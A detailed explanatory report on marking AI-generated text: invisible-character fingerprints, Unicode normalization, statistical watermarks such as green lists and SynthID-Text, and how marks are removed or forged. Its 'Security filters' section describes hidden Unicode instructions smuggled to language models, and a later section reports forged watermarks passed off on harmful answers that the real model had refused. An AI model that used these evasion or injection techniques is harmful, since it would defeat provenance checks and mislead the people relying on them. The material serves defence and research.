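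| Alteration | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|
| All letters to lower case | 100% | 0% |
| Random spelling errors | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for half the words | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Some tokens repeated or deleted | 58.4% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into French or Russian and back | 0% | 0% |

The invisible marks sit between words, so edits within words don't remove them. When a model paraphrases the text, it writes a new one, which contains invisible characters only if the model outputs them. Paraphrasing also weakens statistical watermarks, but here it removed every invisible mark.

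A model can copy invisible characters along with the visible text. Li and colleagues asked three chatbots to make exact copies of text containing invisible characters, and DeepSeek reproduced all 130. A model asked only to fix the commas in a marked text might therefore carry part of the mark into its answer.

### What Unicode normalization changes

Some programs normalize text before storing or comparing it, converting different encodings of the same text into one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike, such as the two encodings of "é". They are compatibility equivalent if they represent the same underlying character but may look or behave differently, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9.

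Converting text to NFC, the form C2PA uses before hashing, takes three steps. A program first breaks each character into its canonical parts, so the single character "é" becomes "e" plus U+0301. It then puts any accents on the same letter into a fixed order. Finally, it rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a combined character for them, apart from a few listed exceptions. NFKC differs only in the first step, where the program also swaps characters for their compatibility equivalents. The last step doesn't undo those swaps, so a superscript 9 comes out as an ordinary 9.

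A mark's survival thus depends on whether Unicode's data lists an equivalent for its characters. The Unicode Consortium's chart of general punctuation gives canonical equivalents for only two of the spaces, compatibility equivalents for the others, and no equivalents of either kind for the zero-width characters.

| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, non-joiner, joiner and word joiner | Unchanged | Unchanged |
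| Variation selectors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Three-per-em space, U+2004 | Unchanged | Ordinary space |
| Narrow no-break space, U+202F | Unchanged | Ordinary space |
| En quad, U+2000 | En space, U+2002 | Ordinary space |
| Non-breaking hyphen, U+2011 | Unchanged | Hyphen, U+2010 |
| Small Roman numeral 100, U+217D | Unchanged | Latin c |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Right single quotation mark, U+2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

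NFC does almost no damage to character marks. NFKC completely erases Whitemark and *Innamark*, along with the Roman numerals and spaces used by Rizzo and colleagues, but it leaves zero-width fingerprints intact. It also preserves the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "a".

In Nemecek and colleagues' tests across 40 language varieties, text kept an average of 99% of its capacity for hidden data after NFC and 83% after NFKC. NFKC removed 96% of the look-alikes that are compatibility variants, but kept 93% of those borrowed from other scripts. The remaining 4% of variants survived because the Python library they used has older Unicode data that lacks the newest characters. Two programs that apply NFKC can therefore leave slightly different marks behind. Unicode's stability policy guarantees the same result in every version for characters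 that both programs support.

Text is more likely to undergo NFC normalization than NFKC, and NFC affects marks less. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommends NFC for all content. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it can change the meaning. For example, NFKC turns 10⁹ into 109.

### Lists of allowed characters

A programmer can remove the characters that normalization leaves by listing either which characters to delete or which to keep. A deletion list misses any character its author doesn't know about. BASHing data's *How to watermark a UTF-8 plain text file* (2021) marks a poem by putting a left-to-right mark (U+200E) at the start of lines 1, 3, 4 and 6. This character is invisible and has a legitimate use in documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. A filter that deletes only the four best-known zero-width characters would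 miss it, along with most of the 130 that Li and colleagues found.

A filter that keeps only listed characters has no such gap, because it deletes everything its author didn't think of, but this can include characters the text needs. If the list contains only basic English characters, a Hindi text disappears. If it contains the Hindi letters but not the joiners, the words remain but some consonants may take the wrong shape. Losing the invisible characters also spoils Persian plurals, Thai line breaks and the family emoji. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales all turn into the same black flag, because each is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters.

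These losses are not rare. Nemecek and colleagues used ordinary translated sentences in 40 language varieties, and in 22 of them the text already contained some of the invisible characters they wanted to use as marks.

A better filter checks the characters on either side of each zero-width character. It can remove a non-joiner between two English letters, where it does nothing useful, but must keep one between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. A non-joiner has no visible effect after a letter such as alef, which never connects to the next one. Such a filter needs rules for every script, and someone who knows the rules can hide a mark in places where the filter keeps these characters.

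### Removal without a key

English text is easy to clean thoroughly. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) lists five operations that together undo nearly every kind of character edit: deleting invisible characters, applying NFKC, replacing look-alikes with the letters they imitate, converting to lower case, and turning unusual spaces into ordinary ones. Converting to lower case is useful for comparing texts but isn't needed to remove a mark.

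*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how much this kind of cleaning damages the text. The researchers inserted zero-width characters into documents to confuse AI-text detectors, then deleted them, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. This restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The originals of the other 3% probably contained characters, such as unusual spaces or symbols, that the cleaning also changed.

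Nemecek and colleagues ran a similar combination against a detector that had both the secret key and the original text. The detector's performance fell to chance in all 40 language varieties.

Removing a mark is much easier than preserving one. A mark survives only if every later program keeps it, and the person who hides it may also need a key, a checksum and a list of recipients. Someone can remove it without a key, a language model or any knowledge of the method, and the text loses no quality. They don't even have to know that there is a mark, because cleaning an unmarked text does no harm. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that free web pages remove marks at the press of a button. Encrypting or signing a mark protects its content but doesn't prevent its removal.

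### Whether language models notice the marks

The characters reach the models. Li and colleagues checked ten tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and nine produced at least one token for each of the 130 invisible characters. The tenth ignored six of them.

In December 2025, Hellmeier tested how language models handle text with hidden messages, using GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Teuken 7B, a small European model. Each of ten methods hid the words "Secret Message" in the same dummy text. Hellmeier ran three experiments, giving the models more help each time.

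In the first test, the models only had to say whether a text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only *Innamark*, which Hellmeier helped to develop. Teuken 7B recognised only the text marked by StegCloak, which all six models caught. *Innamark* was the hardest to detect, and four of the six models missed it.

In the second, the models knew the method but never extracted the exact message in 60 attempts. The closest answer was Gemini's "this is a secret message" for StegCloak. Most answers were "Unsure", and Llama 3.3 sometimes gave the method's name as the message.

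In the third test, the models also received the method's source code, which was too long for Teuken 7B. GPT-5 now recovered the exact message from five of the ten texts. Gemini recovered four exactly and a fifth in lower case. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered none. Claude's output was some version of "Hello World" seven times, which suggests a guess based on what programmers usually put in examples.

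"Secret Message" is a stock phrase too, so some of the partial successes may have been guesses. A random string would have made a better test. Hellmeier used one dummy text, one message and one run per question, although the same model can answer differently when asked again. The models could not run code, and all of them are now at least a generation old.

Hellmeier did not ask the models to remove a mark, but suggests this for future research. The result would matter less than it might seem, because a model does not need to decode a message to delete it. A model that can write one line of Python can strip the characters without detecting them.

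### Security filters

Attackers can also use invisible characters to write instructions that a person doesn't see but a language model may follow. The defense is to delete these characters before the model reads the text, which also removes any provenance mark made of them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells developers to remove "unnecessary Unicode characters" from user input before passing it to a model. Its *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* deals with the tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F), which are also used in British flag emoji. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) recommends normalization for systems that feed web pages to a model, saying it removes zero-width characters and look-alikes. NFKC normalization alone would remove neither the zero-width space (U+200B) nor a Cyrillic "а", so developers who follow this advice need the other cleaning steps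 too.

Filtering of invisible characters is common but inconsistent. In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* reported that Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability in its Copilot assistant and that the publishing software WordPress seemed to drop tag characters. In the chatbot test by Li and colleagues, ChatGPT repeated only 32 of the 130 invisible characters, while DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat repeated them all. The test can't show whether a filter deleted the other 98 or the model left them out. *On Seeding Watermarks* studied teachers who hide an instruction in an assignment so that a chatbot's answer reveals when a student has pasted the assignment in. In five of the thirteen configurations tested, either a filter or the tokenizer kept the hidden text from reaching the model.

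A filter that removes only tag characters leaves a fingerprint made of zero-width spaces intact. Long marks are most at risk. A filter can't distinguish thousands of consecutive variation selectors that encode a C2PA manifest from thousands that encode an attack on a language model, and few legitimate texts contain anything like them. A program could protect the model and keep the evidence by checking the manifest, saving the result separately, and then deleting the characters. However, text copied out of that program would no longer carry the credential.

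## How statistical watermarks work and how well they survive

Deleting invisible characters doesn't remove a statistical watermark, because the mark is in the model's choice of words. It also survives printing and retyping. But the mark can only be detected in fairly long text, and it weakens as people rewrite the text.

### Green lists and red lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same previous token always gives the same lists. If the provider adds a secret key to the hash, only someone with the key can reconstruct the lists.

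In the strictest version, the model may pick only green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know the lists will pick a red token about half the time. Their chance of writing T tokens without a red one is 1/2ᵀ, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens. But sometimes only one token fits. If "Obama" is on the red list that follows "Barack", the model can never write the full name.

The practical version favours green tokens without banning red ones. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities, which multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. For example, after "The meeting starts at", the model might give "nine", a red token, a probability of 0.3 and "ten", a green token, 0.25. If the green tokens together have half the total probability, a watermark with δ = 2 lowers "nine" to 0.07 and raises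 "ten" to 0.44, and the model picks some green token 88% of the time. But if the model is 99.9% sure of a red token, the same watermark lowers that token's probability only to about 99.3%, so the watermark shows up mainly where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from.

The lists can depend on several previous tokens instead of one. This makes them harder for an outsider to work out from the model's output, but easier to disrupt by editing. If each list depends on the previous five tokens, changing one token changes the lists for the next five. For this simple design, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three previous tokens.

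### Counting green tokens

The detector needs the key and the tokenizer, but not the model. It cuts the text into tokens, rebuilds the lists at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g is the number of green tokens. An unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and z measures how far above that the count is, in standard deviations.

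Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study published by the European Commission, gives an example with 100 tokens, of which 72 are green. With γ = 0.5,

z = (72 − 50) / √25 = 4.4

About 5 in a million unmarked texts would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed.

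A 25-token text with the same green share has 18 green tokens. Its score is (18 − 12.5)/2.5 = 2.2, half the earlier score from a quarter of the text. The usual approximation puts the chance of a score at least this high in unmarked text at 1.4%, and an exact calculation puts it at 2.2%, or about one text in 46. The earlier score was close to conclusive evidence, but a teacher could expect to see this one by accident in two classes' homework. At 72% green, a text needs 83 tokens to reach the cut-off.

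A smaller green list makes each green token stronger evidence of a watermark. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 36-token text without a watermark would be expected to have nine green tokens. The watermarked text had 28, and the probability of that by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

These probabilities assume that each token is an independent coin toss. If a text repeats "Barack Obama" twenty times, the repeats all share the same toss, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

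One test used about 500 texts of 200 tokens, written by the small model OPT-1.3B. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4% of the marked texts and raised no false alarms. With δ = 1, which interferes less with the writing, it found 76.7%.

### Text with little choice

Most of the misses were texts with low entropy, meaning that the model had few plausible options at each step. In one, the model continued a newspaper interview by repeating the original almost word for word, and the result scored −1.13. Another was a sports report full of match times in a fixed format. The detector missed none of the three-quarters of texts with the highest entropy.

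This problem affects every watermark that works through token choices, and it may grow. Dathathri, See and colleagues note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. OPT-1.3B dates from 2022, so its results may overstate how well the same scheme would work on a current model.

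### Replacing the dice

Green lists distort the model's probabilities even when the results are averaged over many lists. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and half of the remaining probability is green, setting δ = 2 changes the token's probability to 0.94 when it is green and 0.68 when it is red. The average is 0.81, so the most likely word appears less often than it would without the watermark.

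Other schemes keep the probabilities and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows pi can tell from a record of the game that its digits determined the moves.

Puccetti credits an early version of the idea to Aaronson and Kirchner, who proposed it in 2022. From the key and the preceding tokens, the software calculates a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the highest value of

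rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave the token. Here is how three of the tokens might compare.

| Token | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| ten | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| noon | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The model writes "ten" unless some other token scores above 0.41. A likely token can win with a middling number, while an unlikely one needs a number very close to 1. If the numbers are random, the exponent keeps each token's chance of winning at pᵢ, the same as without the watermark. This is because −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ, and the token whose event happens first wins. To detect the mark, someone with the key recalculates r for each token in the text and checks whether too many of the values are close to 1.

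The output is unchanged only on average over many keys or contexts. With the same key and prompt, the numbers never change, so the model would give every user the same answer. Dathathri and colleagues found that this method and their own both reduce the variety between responses, though theirs gives a better trade-off between variety and detection.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

That method, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, picks each token by a knockout tournament. In the three-round version, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, possibly with repeats. It uses the key and the last four tokens to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Suppose the scores are as follows.

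| Token | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ten | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| noon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| eight | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The eight candidates are four copies of "nine", two of "ten", one "noon" and one "eight". In round 1, "ten" beats "nine", "noon" beats "nine", "ten" beats "eight", and the last two copies of "nine" are paired, so "nine" advances. In round 2, one "ten" beats "noon". The other "ten" ties with "nine", and a random draw picks "nine". In round 3, "nine" beats "ten" by 1 to 0, and the model writes "nine".

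Tokens that win tournaments tend to have more 1s than tokens picked in the ordinary way. The detector recalculates every token's scores and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more.

A little algebra shows why the tournament doesn't favour any word in the long run. Let G be the combined probability of all the tokens that score 1 in a round. Working through the possible pairs, a token's chance of coming out of the round is

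p × (2 − G) if it scores 1

p × (1 − G) if it scores 0

Suppose the token "nine" has a probability of 0.3. When it scores 1, G, the total probability of tokens that score 1, averages 0.65, because on average half of the other tokens' 0.7 also scores 1. The probability of "nine" then rises to 0.3 × 1.35 = 0.405. When it scores 0, G averages 0.35 and the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The two cases are equally likely, so the average probability stays at 0.3. The average is preserved only when each match has two candidates. Larger matches give a stronger mark but change the average output.

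Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments. Actually running a tournament of that size would require over a billion candidates for each token, but software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. More rounds give the detector more evidence per token, but with diminishing returns, because each round leaves less choice for the next.

### The test on Gemini

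Google tested the watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

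Users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not a random sample, and they judge one answer at a time, so they would not notice if answers became less varied. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference either. This is good evidence that readers can't tell the difference. But the Gemini test measured only quality, and did not measure how many of those answers a detector would have recognised after users edited them.

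The watermark also added little computing time. With 30 rounds, the open model Gemma 7B took 15.615 milliseconds per token, up from 15.527 without the watermark. After the test, Google turned the watermark on for Gemini.

### Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, citing the EU's AI Act. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Nothing in the mark identifies the user, so it is a watermark rather than a fingerprint.

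Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 14 models with full support by November, from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2. These carry the mark in Anthropic's own products and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Four older models had only partial support. Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly it samples tokens.

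Anthropic says the mark is weak in short passages, factual passages and code. Short passages contain few word choices, and factual ones may contain hardly any. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code also has to be exact, though a comment or an arbitrary name can carry some of the mark. Puccetti describes research schemes for code that work on the same principle and mark only the tokens where the model is unsure.

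Proofread text is another weak case, because nearly all the words are the user's. If Claude chose only 20 tokens in a 500-token essay, and 72% of those were green, the green-list formula would give an expected score of roughly 0.4, far below any sensible cut-off. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

Anthropic says light editing probably won't erase the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Raschka, an independent AI researcher, expects moderate to severe rephrasing by a model that doesn't watermark its output to be enough to remove it. Raschka adds that this may make the text worse, because someone who doesn't know which words carry the watermark has to change many words.

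Anthropic gives no detection rates or false positive rates in the announcement or the help page. It has opened its detector in private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and some of them may be able to measure those rates.

### Copying and word edits

Pasting a text into an email or changing its font doesn't affect the watermark, because every token stays the same. Accurate retyping and text recognition also preserve it. The watermark is weaker in a short quotation only because there are fewer tokens to count.

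Changing one token can weaken the watermark at two positions, because each token also helps determine the green list for the next one. Suppose someone replaces a fifth of the tokens in a marked text without knowing the lists. About 36% of positions then contain a new token or immediately follow one, and on average half of those positions are green. If the text was 72% green, it drops to 64%.

| Length | z before editing | z after replacing a fifth of the tokens |
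|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 13.9 | 8.9 |

With a cut-off of z = 4, a rate of editing that hides the mark in a paragraph leaves it obvious in a long article. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate a worse case, in which an attacker who knows the lists replaces 200 of 1,000 tokens, chosen to do the most damage. If every token was green at first, 600 remain green and z is 6.3, still above the cut-off. They estimate that an attacker must change at least about a quarter of the tokens to remove the mark from a long text.

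Some designs avoid the knock-on effect. Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text, so changing a word affects only that word. Puccetti also describes a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that can detect a mark in as few as 35 tokens even after half of them are randomly edited, though this depends heavily on the text's entropy. But according to Rijo, changing a quarter of the words is usually enough to defeat OpenAI's watermark.

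In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) measured how changes to a text affect detection of the Unigram watermark. They generated texts from 100 prompts, altered each in nine ways and ran the detector again.

| Change to the text | Average z |
|---|---|
| None | 8.43 |
| Some neighbouring words swapped | 7.31 |
| Translated into German and back | 6.30 |
| Up to a tenth of the words deleted | 6.08 |
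| Translated into French and back | 6.03 |
| Up to 30% of the main words replaced with synonyms | 5.46 |
| Paraphrased by BART | 4.22 |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus | 0.93 |
| Unmarked text, for comparison | −0.52 |

BART and Pegasus are older and much smaller than current language models, but Pegasus still nearly erased the mark. Its output also had fewer grammatical errors than the original. Synonym replacement damaged the mark less but raised the average number of errors in the text from 3 to 31.

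### Paraphrase and translation

Ng and colleagues report that Pegasus removed the mark from 23% of the texts, but they counted a mark as removed only if z fell below zero. At that cut-off, a detector would also flag a large share of unmarked texts. With a cut-off of 4, it would have missed every Pegasus paraphrase, since the highest score was 3.54. Their SynthID-Text result, that 14% of the Pegasus paraphrases fell below 0.5, calls for the same caution because 0.5 is the score expected of unmarked text.

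*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a variant of the green list for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. In a test with a controlled rate of false positives, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrased the marked texts. The detector still recognised 57.0% of the texts from one marked model and 34.9% of those from another. It flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts that Qwen had paraphrased in the same way.

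Rewriting can change the scores of unmarked text too, so a cut-off that gives 1% false positives on ordinary text may give a different rate on paraphrases. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a test with 200-token completions and nominal false positive rates of 1% and 5%. The test included paraphrases and translations of only the marked texts, and the paper warns that the stated rates may not apply to paraphrases or to German and French.

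A watermark is also easier to detect after paraphrasing if the text is long. A paraphrase usually keeps some phrases intact, which is why a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer's group, as Puccetti describes it, found paraphrasing less destructive than one might expect. If a paraphrase leaves the text 56% green, the score reaches 4 only after about 1,110 tokens, so the mark would be lost in an email but might be detectable in a long essay.

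In the test of Unigram, translating text into another language and back weakened the watermark surprisingly little. One likely reason is that many of the original words return, and Unigram's detection doesn't depend on their order. A watermark is harder to detect if the text stays in the new language, because the translation program has chosen every token, leaving almost no signal for an ordinary token-based detector.

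Researchers still dispute whether any watermark design can resist a determined attacker. Puccetti describes a 2024 proof that someone who can judge a text's quality, and keep making small changes that preserve that quality, will eventually remove any strong watermark. In 2025, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the attack and found that watermarks can resist it in practice. The proof shows that removal eventually succeeds, but how long it takes matters more to someone with a deadline, such as a student with an essay due the next day.

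### Character changes and tokens

A statistical watermark contains no hidden characters, but adding them to the text can damage it. A misspelling, a homoglyph or a zero-width character inside a word can make the tokenizer split the word differently, so the detector checks tokens that the model never chose. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, tested five watermarking schemes on two models. It found that when the attacker had no access to the detector, changing characters removed watermarks more efficiently than changing whole words or sentences.

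The obvious defence is to normalize the text before checking it, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended. This can remove invisible characters and reverse many substitutions of look-alike characters, but it doesn't correct misspellings. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can find a way around any fixed defence.

Damage to a watermark can also be accidental. If an employer puts a zero-width fingerprint into a memo that Claude wrote, the fingerprint may break up some of the tokens that Claude's watermark depends on. A detector that removes the fingerprint first should still find the watermark.

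### Comparing the three kinds of mark

According to Puccetti, most studies of statistical watermarks only test texts of at least 30 to 50 words, because detection is much less reliable on shorter ones. A signed credential works at any length, but a signature means little on a sentence that thousands of people might write.

Statistical watermarks also need more upkeep than zero-width fingerprints. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that a provider has to keep old keys and tokenizers to check old texts, since model upgrades and key changes would otherwise make earlier marks unreadable. A plain zero-width fingerprint needs only its alphabet and the list of recipients. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can leave out the statistical mark, just as they can leave out a filter that adds invisible characters.

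The table assumes that the signed credential is in invisible characters, as in C2PA's method for plain text.

| | Character mark | Signed credential in text | Statistical watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole text | Often survives, depending on the program | Survives if the program keeps every character | Survives |
| Quoting a short excerpt | Survives if the excerpt contains a complete mark | Usually lost or invalid | Weak or undetectable |
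| Changing a few words | Often survives, especially if repeated | Signature check fails | Usually survives in a long text |
| Retyping or text recognition | Usually lost | Lost | Survives if the copy is accurate |
| Cleaning out unusual characters | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Paraphrase by another model | Usually lost | Lost or invalid | Often lost, especially in a short text |
| Translation by another model | Usually lost | Lost or invalid | Mostly lost, but may survive translation back |
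| Minimum length | A few characters or gaps between words | None for the visible text, but thousands of invisible characters | About 30 to 50 words, and often much more |
| Key | Optional | Private key to sign, public key to check | Usually a secret key to mark and to check |
| Cost of removal | One command, with no change to the words | One command, with no change to the words | Rewriting much of the text, possibly with some loss of quality |

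## False accusations and forged marks

A detector can correctly identify its target pattern and still lead to a false accusation. The invisible characters may have come from ordinary software, or someone may have forged the mark. A model may only have edited or translated what a person wrote. With a statistical watermark, an unmarked text can also score above the cut-off by chance. A provider's calculated false-positive rate usually covers only that last error.

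### Invisible characters from ordinary software

French typography puts a narrow no-break space (U+202F) before question marks, exclamation marks and semicolons, and a no-break space (U+00A0) before colons and inside quotation marks. Word processors set to French can add no-break spaces automatically, so a French student's essay may contain dozens of unusual spaces that the student didn't knowingly type.

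Since 2022, software has also been adding U+202F, the narrow no-break space, to English text. The Unicode Consortium maintains CLDR, a shared collection of date, time and number formats that many programs rely on. Version 42 put U+202F between the time and "AM" or "PM" in English. Java 20 adopted the change, and some programs that expected an ordinary space could no longer read the times. Recent versions of macOS use the same character in screenshot names when the computer is set to a 12-hour clock. A student who pastes one of these names into a lab report also pastes in the character, which people took for a ChatGPT watermark in 2025.

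Web pages are another source. Designers use no-break and zero-width spaces to control where lines break. Some web-based editors also insert a zero-width space to hold the cursor's place. Anyone who quotes from such a page may copy the characters along with the words.

Even a homoglyph can be a typing error. On the standard Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic "с" shares a key with the Latin "c". Someone who switches layouts a moment too late can type an English word with a Cyrillic first letter and see nothing wrong.

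An investigator can often recognise these cases by where the characters sit. Narrow spaces that appear only in times and French quotations are ordinary formatting. If the scheme gives its marks a structure, checking for it also helps rule out accidents. Whitemark's detector has no structure to check, so a single stray U+2004 sets it off. In the memo scheme with 4,096 recipients, every string of twelve zero-width spaces and non-joiners decodes to a recipient's number. With a 32-bit checksum, a random string would pass only about once in 4.3 billion tries, but the checksum wouldn't protect against someone copying a valid mark.

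### Accusations so far

There seems to be no well-documented case of a student being accused because of hidden characters, but students have faced accusations on other grounds. *Accused* (2023) collected 49 Reddit posts by students whose teachers suspected them of using ChatGPT. Most of these students said they had been falsely accused.

A student whose text contains stray characters may also be accused of trying to evade detection software. Copyleaks' *Basics of Hidden Characters and How to Find Them* treats invisible characters and foreign look-alike letters as tricks that students use for this purpose. Some students do use them, but a program that only searched for such letters would also flag a Russian speaker's typing error.

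The closest documented case involves hidden formatting code. On 29 June 2026, anonymous fans of the television series *Heated Rivalry* published a 25-page document about AI use in fan fiction. It listed 38 works whose HTML contained a wrapper specific to Claude, left behind when someone pasted text straight from the chatbot into the editor of the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. According to Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning*, one story by a popular writer who had denied using AI contained two wrappers, and another writer's story contained 402. Several writers hid or deleted their work.

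This is better evidence than an odd space, because the wrapper came from one identifiable program. But it couldn't show how a writer had used Claude. One fan-fiction author told Fansplaining that some of the exposed writers said they had used Claude for a single part or for coding, while others blamed an editor. Two wrappers in a long story could fit any of those explanations. The document's compilers warned that a story without the wrapper could still be AI-written, because the wrapper disappears if the text is pasted through another program first.

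### Pasting a mark into someone else's text

Anyone can forge a plain character mark by copy and paste, without knowing what the characters mean. Suppose an employee has a text that carries a colleague's fingerprint, copies the invisible characters into a different confidential document, and leaks that document. The decoder then returns the colleague's number, although the colleague may never have seen the leaked document.

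The employer could replace each recipient's number with a long code calculated from the number and a secret key. Nobody without the key could then invent a valid code for a colleague. But if the code depends only on the number and the key, it is the same in every document, so an employee can still copy a colleague's code from one document into another.

To prevent this, the calculation must also include the text, as it does in Rizzo and colleagues' authentication code, so that the code fails in any other document. Recipients of the same memo can still swap marks.

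*TimeMark* (2026), which considers watermarks as evidence in court, points out that forging a watermark creates false evidence, while stripping one only removes evidence. It adds that researchers have focused on stripping.

### Learning a statistical watermark

A statistical watermark has no separate characters to copy, so to put one on new text, a forger has to learn which word choices the key makes more likely.

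Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that a watermark can be forged cheaply. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model and compared them with an unmarked model's answers, counting how often each token followed particular earlier tokens. A token that was unusually common in the watermarked answers in a given context was probably on the green list for that context. They then made another model favour those tokens as it wrote. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 queries gave nearly the same results.

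On average, more than 80% of the forged texts both passed as watermarked, using a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand, and were good enough for GPT-4 to accept their quality. When the researchers paraphrased an existing unmarked text and added the watermark at the same time, at least 74% of attempts succeeded. They could also add the mark to harmful answers. In one test, the watermarked model refused every harmful request, but 87% of the forged answers to such requests passed as its work.

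Those results came from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and from watermarks in the green-list family. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) notes that most early research on watermark stealing had the same focus. The watermarks in Gemini and Claude use a different method, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to them.

Later attacks apply more broadly. *DITTO* (2025) forges a watermark by distillation, since a model trained on marked text can pick up the mark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) needs no access to the detector and only 100 pairs of texts, each a human passage and a watermarked paraphrase of it. It performed strongly against six schemes, including some that, like SynthID-Text, change how the software picks tokens instead of raising some tokens' scores.

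The number of earlier tokens a watermark depends on also affects how easily it can be forged. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tried to learn a watermark from collected text without using a detector. They could forge the mark on most texts when each token choice depended on the two previous tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it depended on three.

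### What a public detector gives away

Providers usually keep their detectors private because a forger could use one to check each attempt. Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much a detector helps a forger. They took 1,000 human-written answers from Reddit and tried to add a watermark by either rephrasing each whole answer or replacing a tenth of its words.

| What the forger can see | Forgeries that passed, across four watermarks |
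|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 0.4% |
| A yes or no for the whole text | At most 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 39% to 79%, using the better of the two methods |

A detector that returns only an overall probability is nearly as risky as one that reveals every token's score, because the forger can estimate a token's contribution from how much it changes the probability. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less. The forger can still submit different texts until one passes by chance, but at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, this takes about a thousand attempts on average, and the provider can limit the number of queries.

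One proposed defence uses two keys. For each token, the software picks one key at random, so each key accounts for about half the watermark. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. In genuine text, the two halves should be about equally strong, but a forger who can see only the public scores will strengthen the public half and leave the private half unchanged.

To check a text for forgery, the provider subtracts each token's private score from its public score and adds up the differences. It then repeats the sum many times, reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences, as if it had swapped the two keys at those tokens. If the real total is higher than nearly all of the random ones, the provider treats the text as forged.

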